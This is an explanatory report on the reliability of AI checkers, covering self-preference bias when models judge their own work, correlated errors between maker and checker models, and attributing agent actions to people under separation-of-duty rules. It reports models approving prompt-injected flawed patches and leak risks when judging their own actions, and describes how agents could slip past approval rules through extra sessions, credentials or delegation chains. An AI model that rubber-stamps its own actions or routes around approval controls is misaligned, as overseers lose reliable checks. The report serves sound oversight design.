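The models, all from 2025 or earlier, came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The tasks included fixing software bugs, judging the security of code, and using a computer to handle email and warning messages.

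#### What changed

In the software task, a model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran tests to see whether the patch worked. The chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches.

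Another experiment used patches in which models had introduced security flaws by following a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the material they were reading. A model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. That ratio applies to one setting and does not show how common such approvals were, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

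In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of sending out a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it was judging its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

#### Why the effect is stronger for the model's own actions

The bias might arise only because models give higher ratings to anything in their own earlier messages. To test this, Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patch in a second model's earlier message and had the second model rate it. The rating usually rose much less than it did for the second model's own patch, and often did not rise at all. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way.

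They also told a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch. Average ratings were typically within half a point, on a ten-point scale, of those for patches described as another model's work. In the software tasks, the large effect therefore occurred only when the model had really written the patch and the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model somehow recognises its own answer, and that producing the answer works like a commitment, which biases the later judgement. They did not establish how this happens inside the model. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the bias, because the same model separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation.

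The pattern did not hold in 200 computer-use scenarios, where ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions. The effect was weaker and less consistent for essays and multiple-choice questions. The experiments used short, simple conversations, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after an agent had worked on a task for hours.

Testing a model on actions it didn't take may not show how well it checks its own. Suppose Ann's company tests the agent on last month's orders, which employees wrote. The agent might catch nearly all the bad ones, then do much worse when checking orders it has just created.

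### Evidence for commitment to an earlier choice

A model is less likely to change its first answer when it can see it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, received advice and then answered again. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible.

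Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the share of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's response:

1 − (success with the error in the model's response ÷ success with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 28% of the time when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

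Tsui's models had not made these errors, so the error's position alone made a difference, whereas in Khullar and colleagues' experiment it often did not. One possible reason is that Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, while Tsui let the model continue its response without asking it to check anything. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that prompting a model to reconsider can offset much of the effect of position.

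Training data may explain why models need this prompt. Tsui found that a typical example in several common training sets contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while examples that teach models to reason at length contained dozens. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

However, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting an agent's order as somebody else's work may therefore help little if the agent got it wrong because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

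### Does it help to hide the author's name?

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences that the researchers supplied. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

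Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers allowed for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness. This analysis left out two judges whose ratings varied too little, with at least 81% of them on two neighbouring scores. The researchers then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own received an average rating of about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's received about 4.5, whoever had made them. All ten models gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

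The effect of naming the author is similar in size here and in the study by Khullar and colleagues, even though they found that it made little difference. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a range of ten. Labels seem to have a small effect, which is easy to overlook beside the much larger one that Khullar and colleagues found when a model judged its own earlier message. Removing labels is still worthwhile because it takes no effort.

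### Other ways to reduce the bias

Longer reasoning has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their stricter baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased. Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about risky code and saw no consistent improvement.

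*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes another attempt to reduce self-preference, by adjusting a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Roytburg and colleagues warn that such methods may target the wrong problem if researchers have mistaken a judge's uncertainty for self-preference.

The simplest remedy, which Khullar and colleagues recommend, is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process the material again. A separate problem is that a second instance with a fresh context, or a different model, may share the first instance's errors.

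An outside test can help even when the model cannot find its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 difficult factual questions, and it first answered 49% correctly. After two rounds of unaided self-review, its accuracy fell to 43%. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, its accuracy rose to 59%. They point out that in practice nobody would need the model if the correct answers were already available. However, a company can often test part of an answer without having all of it.

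In Ann's company, a program could compare the price on order 7 with the supplier's current catalogue and send the order back to the agent until the two match. The agent would not have to find its own mistake. The program must get the catalogue directly from the supplier, not from the agent, or it will repeat the mistake of Dixon's auditors. A correct price does not show that anybody needed the paper, so somebody still has to decide whether to buy it.

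## 1986 to 2026: Measuring whether two checkers fail independently

Moving an order into a new conversation helps only if the second reader does not make the same mistake as the first. Two parties' errors are correlated if they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Researchers first measured this carefully in the 1980s, using computer programs instead of approvers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

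In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 input in 1,000,000. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether the failures are independent.

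Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the output of a thoroughly tested reference program.

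Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared mistake involved programs from both universities. One mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 tests, and another failed 37 of the same tests.

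However, programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more programs fail together on only eight tests.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

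### The same task for coding agents

Coding agents can now write many versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, and asked each for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

In a million further tests, two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115.36 expected if they failed independently. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different coding tools.

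The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is large enough to contain them.

Ron and colleagues traced other failures to an ambiguous passage about angles. Its two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers once the program rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared mistakes in their experiment came from the specification. Ann's company could have a similar problem. If she asks for "ten packs" and the supplier sells packs of 100 and 500 sheets, the agent that creates the order and the agent that checks it may make the same wrong guess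 about which size she meant.

#### What voting achieved

Majority voting reduced failures even though they were correlated. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average fell from 387.44 failures for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The averages make voting look somewhat better than it was, because one program failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. A group of three can outvote one bad program, but not a mistake that two of its members share. No group failed more than 419 tests. In each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on exactly 419 tests, so a single small set of difficult inputs probably caused most of the groups' failures.

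*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a broader study, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when one model wrote all five. Rewording the prompt barely changed how often programs failed together.

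Yet the single-model groups were right slightly more often than the mixed groups (94% vs. 91%). Five good programs can be reliable even if voting adds little. A company that replaced a strong model with a weak one to get more variety might end up with more errors.

### The arithmetic of shared difficulty

These experiments compared the number of joint failures with a prediction that treats every test as equally hard for a given program. But some cases are hard for everyone, which is enough to make errors coincide. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, and found stronger correlation on the extreme ones.

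When one party makes something and another checks it, the important figure is how often an error gets past both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) derives this figure from Eckhardt and Lee's earlier theory of program failures. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the maker gets case *x* wrong, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses such an error. If the two fail independently on any given case, the probability that an error escapes on that case is *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*).

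The overall probability is the average of this product over all cases. Writing E for an average, the covariance of *b* and *t* is

Cov(*b*, *t*) = E[(*b* − E[*b*])(*t* − E[*t*])].

It is positive if *b* and *t* tend to be high on the same cases. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[*bt*] − E[*b*]E[*t*], so

P(escape) = E[*bt*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The product of the averages is what independence predicts, and the covariance is the correction.

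Suppose Ann's company processes 1,000 orders, of which 80% are routine and 20% are unusual:

| | Routine orders | Unusual orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Maker's error rate | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Checker's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Orders with an error | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Errors that the checker misses | 4 | 36 | 40 |

If the maker and the checker failed independently, 10% × 20% = 2% of the orders, or 20, would contain an undetected error. The true figure is 40, or 4%, so the covariance is 2 percentage points and the ratio of true to predicted errors is 2. Shared difficulty with the unusual orders can cause this excess even if the maker and the checker come from different developers and neither copied the other.

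The company could easily overlook this when it tests the checker. If it plants errors in randomly chosen orders, the checker misses 20% of them. But the maker's 100 errors are mostly in unusual orders, and the checker misses 40 of those errors. Ghanem proposes measuring both rates and dividing the second by the first, which here gives 40% ÷ 20% = 2.

A second checker with the same miss rates would also miss about 22 of the 40 errors that got past the first. The company would expect only 4 if it multiplied the average miss rates.

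A checker whose strengths differ from the maker's could catch more errors than independence predicts. Suppose it misses 24% of errors in routine orders but only 4% in unusual ones. Its average miss rate is still 20%, but only 12 errors get through. The company would do well to choose a checker that is good at whatever the maker does badly, even if another checker has a lower average miss rate.

#### Independence belongs to a pair

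A checker's errors may therefore be nearly independent of one maker's errors and closely correlated with another's. Ghanem recommends measuring the maker and checker together again whenever either model changes. IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for independent verification, requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but two companies can meet this requirement while using the same model, with the same blind spots.

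A person's check can also stop being independent of the agent's. If Bob reads the agent's verdict that order 7 is correct before he opens the order, he may miss an error he would otherwise have found. Ghanem cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a machine's answer uncritically if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it.

Independence is impractical to measure when failures are very rare. If two checkers each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million cases. A company would need several hundred million test cases to see whether the true rate was higher. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Errors in an office's paper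 purchases are much easier to measure because they are more frequent.

### When different models make the same mistake

A checker from another developer may still share the first model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In one collection, covering 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another, covering 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

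When a checker works out the answer itself, it matters whether its wrong answers match the agent's. Suppose the correct price on order 7 is $42 and the agent has written $40. If the checker arrives at $45, the figures disagree and Bob can look into it. If the checker also arrives at $40, the order goes through.

Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. In the larger collection, each factor added about 7 percentage points. But two models from different developers, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

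The comparison with random choices probably exaggerates how alike the models are. A good multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and people would tend to choose it too.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

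*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by counting only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance alone. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

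Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, although that model had scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers as correct, and that model had scored 51%. Self-preference therefore seems to be part of a broader preference for similar models. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

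Newer results are mixed. When Nogueira and colleagues tested generated programs, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though programs by the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests. They recorded which tests each program failed but not whether two programs gave the same wrong output, and they compared only 12 models. The trend that Kim and Goel found may hold for answering questions but not for writing code.

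In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

However, the 0.77 figure is hard to interpret because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who know nothing and always say "about 50%" would both have errors near −0.5 when the answer is "yes" and near +0.5 when it is "no". Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though they share no mistaken belief. The exact figures in these studies may also no longer apply, because developers have replaced most of the models.

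### A fresh session or a different model

If Ann's company has the budget for two reviews of each order, it could use two new sessions of the agent's own model, or one new session and one review by a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared these options in an experiment.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song tried ten arrangements and had each item reviewed three times in each, for a total of 900 sessions.

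In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 42.7%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 still did not fail independently. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65 in common, about 1.2 times as many.

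#### A different reviewer or a better one

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82 of them, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, did no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude did in the original conversation. On a 100-point measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that were correct, Flash scored 24.0 when it could see the original request and 27.0 when it could not, while Claude scored 27.1.

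The best choice also depended on the material. A fresh session of Claude scored highest on code, with 40.7 points against 37.2 for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, every arrangement with a different model beat every arrangement with Claude.

Different models raised some false alarms of their own. Song's automatic classification attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A checker in Ann's company might similarly reject an order for a new printer because the printer came out after the checker was trained.

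Starting a fresh session made little difference by itself. Claude scored 28.6 in a new conversation, only 1.5 points more than in the original one. Khullar and colleagues had found a much larger effect when models judged their own patches. The two results may be compatible, because Song's test used errors that somebody added after Claude wrote the text, rather than Claude's own mistakes. Song's fresh sessions also left out the original request, which may have made some errors harder to find.

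#### How far to trust the result

Song checked the records before the final analysis and found that 92% of the error descriptions in one set of 30 Claude reviews appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that these reviews were real and excluded them, along with 14 sessions in which the call to a model had failed. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against.

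A program decided whether a reviewer had found a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It counted an error as found if the line number matched, even if the reviewer had described a different problem. It also compared the reviewer's words with a Korean answer key, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4.

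Song's main comparison was also among the most favourable possible. The three sets of fresh Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which sets are combined, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pairs still look better, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Song was the only author, used Claude to write the analysis scripts and much of the text, and offers the data only on request. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was using. It may therefore have had access to the answers, although its reviews show no sign that it saw them. As Song suggests, a stronger experiment would separately vary the maker, the checker and the information they receive.

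### Separate evidence

Two models may also fail together because they read the same faulty document. Suppose 1 in 100 of the price lists that suppliers email to Ann's company contains a wrong price for the goods she wants. The agent creates each order from the email, and three models from three developers check the order against the same email. Even if all of them read perfectly, they will approve a wrong price in 1 order out of 100, and adding a fourth model would not change this.

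The company could instead have one checker look up the price in the supplier's online catalogue. If the catalogue is also wrong 1 time in 100, independently of the emails, both are wrong for only 1 order in 10,000. The checker would still notice the error unless both gave the same wrong price. An ordinary model with access to the catalogue would be more useful here than an excellent model that saw only the email.

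The two sources must be separate. If the supplier copies its emailed price lists from the catalogue, a mistake in the catalogue will appear in both. The catalogue also stops being a separate source if the checker sees it only through the agent.

The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of how well the company has checked an order. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends counting the separate sources of evidence behind an approval instead of the votes for it.

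A maker and a checker can share more than evidence. Ghanem's list includes training data, the model they descend from, the developer's training methods, their tools and instructions, the method of checking and the standard they check against. Using models from different developers changes only some of these. Both models may still have learned from the same public websites, and the company may give them the same instructions.

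A fixed program that compares two numbers does not share a language model's blind spots. Ghanem prefers such programs wherever they can do the job, but they find only the errors they were designed to find.

Every check also depends on the standard it uses. Suppose Ann asks an agent for A5 paper, but the office printer takes only A4. The agent orders A5 as requested. One checker compares the order with her request, another compares the price with the catalogue, and both correctly report a match. To find Ann's mistake, somebody has to ask what the paper is for.

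## 2025 to 2026: Attributing an agent's actions to a person

A separation rule requires the checker to be a different party from the maker, however good the checker's evidence is. A company can compare account names if its three employees have one account each. But when agents create and approve orders, each request involves a session, an account, an agent, a model and at least one person, and somebody has to choose which of these to compare.

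### The party function

The rule needs a function that takes any request and returns the party for which it counts. Let *r* be a request to approve order *o*, and let *c*(*o*) be the earlier request that created the order. The enforcement program allows *r* only if

party(*r*) ≠ party(*c*(*o*)).

The company's original test, *p* ≠ creator(*o*), is the special case in which the party is the account.

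Suppose Ann has two agents, agent-1 and agent-2, and Bob has one. All three run the same model. Each has its own credential, such as a password or a digital key, which proves to the purchasing system which account a request comes from. Agent-1 creates order 7 for Ann. The table shows who could then approve the order, in a new session, under five choices of party.

| The party is | Agent-1 again | Agent-1 with a second credential | Ann | Agent-2 | Bob's agent |
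|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The credential | Deny | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The agent | Deny | Deny | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The model | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| The responsible person | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |

If the company counts sessions, agent-1 can approve its own order by starting a new session, much as Ann could with two windows under the ANSI standard. If it counts credentials, the answers depend on how the administrator set up the accounts. In the table, Ann can approve the order because agent-1 has its own credential. If agent-1 logged in as Ann, the same rule would stop her from approving it. Counting agents gives little protection against Ann, who can set up as many agents as she likes.

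Counting models prevents one model from approving its own mistakes, but lets Ann approve a phony order that she told agent-1 to create. Somebody must also decide when two models count as the same. If the developer updates the model overnight, the new version has a different name but may well make the same mistakes.

Only the rule in the last row stops Ann both from approving the order herself and from using her agents to approve it. It does not prevent Bob's agent from repeating agent-1's error, so a company worried about both problems could also require that the approver not run the same model as agent-1. Bob could then approve the order himself or use an agent that runs another model.

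The program can easily read the session, the credential and often the agent from a request. To find the responsible person, it also needs a reliable link from the agent to somebody like Ann.

### Impersonation and delegation

Agents often carry this link in a token, a short signed message that a program sends with its request. Each item of information in a token is called a claim. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without giving it their passwords.

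RFC 8693, a 2020 extension of OAuth, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. Under impersonation, agent-1 gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from Ann. The history then shows Ann as the creator of order 7 even if she has never seen it, just as it would if a software robot had logged in as her.

Under delegation, the token identifies both Ann and agent-1. Agent-1 sends two tokens, one identifying Ann and one identifying itself, to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. The server checks them and issues a third, whose "sub" (subject) claim identifies Ann and whose "act" (actor) claim identifies agent-1. Ann's own token can include a "may_act" claim that specifies who may act for her.

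Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also recommends keeping the two identities apart. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns against letting agents reuse people's credentials, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether an agent or a person acted. It also advises companies to block agents from taking on roles meant for people. Otherwise, agent-1 might take on a human approver's role, and the log would record its approval as a person's.

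One of the methods that AWS describes puts the two names in different places from RFC 8693:

| Claim | Impersonation | Delegation under RFC 8693 | AWS example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Ann | Ann | Agent-1 |
| Additional claim | None | "act": agent-1 | "onBehalfOf": Ann |

Suppose the purchasing program treats the token's subject as the party. With an RFC 8693 token, agent-1's order counts as Ann's, so she can't approve it. With the AWS token, the order counts as agent-1's, so she can approve it. Both tokens contain the same information, but the program has to use the right claim in each to identify the person.

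Either token shows that Ann let agent-1 act for her, but not that she asked for order 7. If a supplier's email contains hidden instructions and agent-1 follows them, the token still identifies Ann. Identifying her is enough for the separation rule, which should stop Ann from approving the order whether or not she wanted it. An investigator deciding whether she is to blame would also need the record of what she asked the agent to do.

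### When one agent uses another

Agents can pass work to other agents. Suppose agent-1 creates order 7 and then asks agent-2 to approve it, passing on Ann's authority. RFC 8693 records such a chain by putting one "act" claim inside another:

- Subject: Ann
  - Current actor: agent-2
    - Earlier actor: agent-1

If the company counts people, it rejects the approval because Ann is the subject of both requests. If it counts agents, it allows the approval because agent-2 is the current actor. The inner claim shows that agent-1 was involved, but under RFC 8693 such claims are for information only, and programs must not use them to decide on access. A company that wanted to block the approval because of the inner claim would have to go beyond the standard.

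The chain also records only who passed on authority. If agent-1 sends Bob's agent a message asking it to approve the order, Bob's agent can approve with Bob's authority, and its token doesn't have to mention agent-1 or Ann. Ann can legitimately ask Bob for an approval, but Bob's agent may treat the message as an instruction and approve without checking anything.

AWS recommends different records for two kinds of agent chain. When a parent agent takes on a sub-agent's role directly, the session name should include the parent's identifier. When agents send each other messages and each keeps its own role, every message should carry a shared identifier, so that an auditor can later reconstruct which agent called which. A program that enforces separation of duty would need to look up this chain before allowing an approval.

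Some researchers want tokens to carry more detail. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes using one token to identify the user, another to describe the agent, and a third to link the two and limit what the agent may do. Under a 2025 draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, users would consent to a particular agent by name, and the resulting token would identify both. NIST was still consulting in early 2026, when it asked in a concept paper how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

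These proposals depend on the login identifying the right person. If Ann knows Bob's password, she can give an agent Bob's authority, and every token the agent uses will identify Bob.

### GitHub's rule for the person who asks

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes, already applies a separation rule to an AI agent's work. A proposed change is called a pull request. The owners of a repository, where a project's code is stored, can require a certain number of approvals before anybody merges the change into the main code. The cloud agent, part of GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, writes changes when a user asks for them.

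If Ann asks Copilot for a change, somebody else has to approve it. GitHub says this maintains the controls its approval rule is supposed to provide. Otherwise, Ann could get around the rule by having Copilot write the code she wanted.

The rule has become broader. In July 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, it covered people who had started the work by assigning Copilot an issue (a description of a bug or task). By May 2026, it covered anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request. Ann could still record an approval, but it did not count toward the required number.

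GitHub does not treat Ann as the author for every purpose. Suppose she asks Copilot to correct the way the purchasing program adds tax:

| Purpose | How GitHub treats the change |
|---|---|
| Author of each commit (a saved set of edits) | Copilot, with Ann as co-author |
| Digital signature | Copilot's |
| Search for pull requests by Ann | Includes this one |
| Release notes | Credit Ann "with @copilot" |
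| Cost of an automatic review | Ann's, or her organisation's if GitHub cannot bill her |
| Required approval | Ann's approval does not count |

GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) introduced the signature in April. It shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who asked for the commit, so the co-author entry matters for attribution. Two changes in June made the requester more visible. GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026) added the pull requests Copilot wrote for Ann to searches for hers, and GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) put her name beside Copilot's in release notes.

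These answers can differ without contradicting each other. Someone tracing a bug may need to know that Copilot wrote the code, but the approval rule depends on Ann having asked for it.

### Shared agents

Suppose Ann and Bob use one purchasing agent with a single account. If the history contains only the agent's name, the program will reject Bob's approval of an order that the agent created for Ann, as it would with the shared "purchasing" account. If the tokens also identify Ann and Bob, the program can check whether they are different people.

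But a correct token is not enough if the agent remembers what each user tells it. Ann could tell the agent that her favourite supplier's prices are always acceptable. If Bob later asks the agent to check order 7, it may approve the order because of what Ann said, even though the token identifies only Bob. To prevent this, the company would need to keep each user's conversations and stored instructions separate.

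AWS keeps the access tokens for outside services separate for each agent and user, so an agent working for Bob can't use a token it obtained for Ann. This protects their accounts, but it does not by itself keep what Ann has told the agent separate from what Bob has told it. AWS also advises against having several agents share one account, because investigators then struggle to tell which agent acted.

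### Scheduled runs with no requester

An agent may also start work without anyone asking for it that day. AWS has such agents act under their own identity alone, so their requests need not identify any user. If the company's program treats the missing user as someone other than Ann, it will let her approve an order that her own scheduled agent created. It would be safer to refuse every approval of the order until someone has recorded who is responsible for the agent.

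GitHub introduced scheduled runs for Copilot in June 2026. According to *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a user writes the instructions once and chooses when they run, for example every night or whenever somebody opens an issue. *About Copilot automations* states that GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that this person cannot approve them.

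This rule gives every scheduled change a responsible person, but it can miss somebody who influenced the change. Suppose Ann creates an automation that has Copilot write the code requested in each new issue, and Carol opens an issue requesting a feature. GitHub attributes the resulting change to Ann. The rule as GitHub describes it does not prevent Carol from approving the change, even though she requested it.

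By default, automations ignore events from people who cannot write to the repository, which helps against outsiders but not against Carol. GitHub notes that an issue or pull request opened by one automation could trigger another. Ann's automation might open an issue that triggers Bob's, which then writes the code. If GitHub attributes the result only to Bob, Ann could approve a change that her own instructions started. A separation rule would have to trace the chain back to the first automation to catch this.

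The automations get less scrutiny than the code they produce. They are private to the person who created them, and even the repository's administrators can't see them. They are stored outside the repository, so changes to their instructions don't need approval through a pull request. But colleagues can read the instructions in the record of each run.

#### Attribution by credential

Attribution can differ for other companies' agents. Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, lets users create automations. In the Cursor forum discussion *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user*, a user asks why a private automation opened a pull request under Cursor's name. According to the reply, the name depends on which GitHub token is available, not on whose automation it is. If the user has not linked a personal GitHub account, the pull request appears under the name "cursor[bot]".

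If a repository stops only the named author of a pull request from approving it, Ann can approve her own automation's changes unless she has linked her GitHub account.

### Two people instruct one agent

Suppose Ann asks an agent to order paper, and Bob tells it to use a different supplier. If the order counts only as Ann's, Bob can approve a supplier he chose himself. The function therefore has to return a set of people, and the program should allow the approval only if

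people(*r*) ∩ people(*o*) = ∅.

Here people(*o*) is everyone who asked an agent to create or change the order, and people(*r*) is everyone responsible for the approval. For order 7, people(*o*) is {Ann, Bob}, so only Carol can approve it.

The same situation can occur on GitHub, where anyone with write access to the repository can comment on Ann's pull request and ask Copilot to change it. GitHub lists the person who asked for a change as the co-author of the commit, so it has the information needed to exclude Bob. But its published rule concerns the person who asked for the pull request, and GitHub does not explain how it counts an approval from someone who later gave Copilot instructions in a comment.

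The company also has to decide how much involvement makes somebody responsible. If Bob only corrects the spelling of the delivery address, excluding him may delay the order for no good reason. But a rule that counts everybody who instructed the agent as responsible is easier to enforce than one that requires a program to judge whose instructions mattered.

### The agent's owner changes

Suppose agent-1 creates order 7 for Ann on Monday, and Bob takes over the agent on Wednesday. On Friday the program looks up the agent's owner and finds Bob. It stops Bob from approving the order and lets Ann approve it, which is the opposite of what the company wants. To avoid this, the program should record the responsible person when the agent acts, instead of looking up the current owner later.

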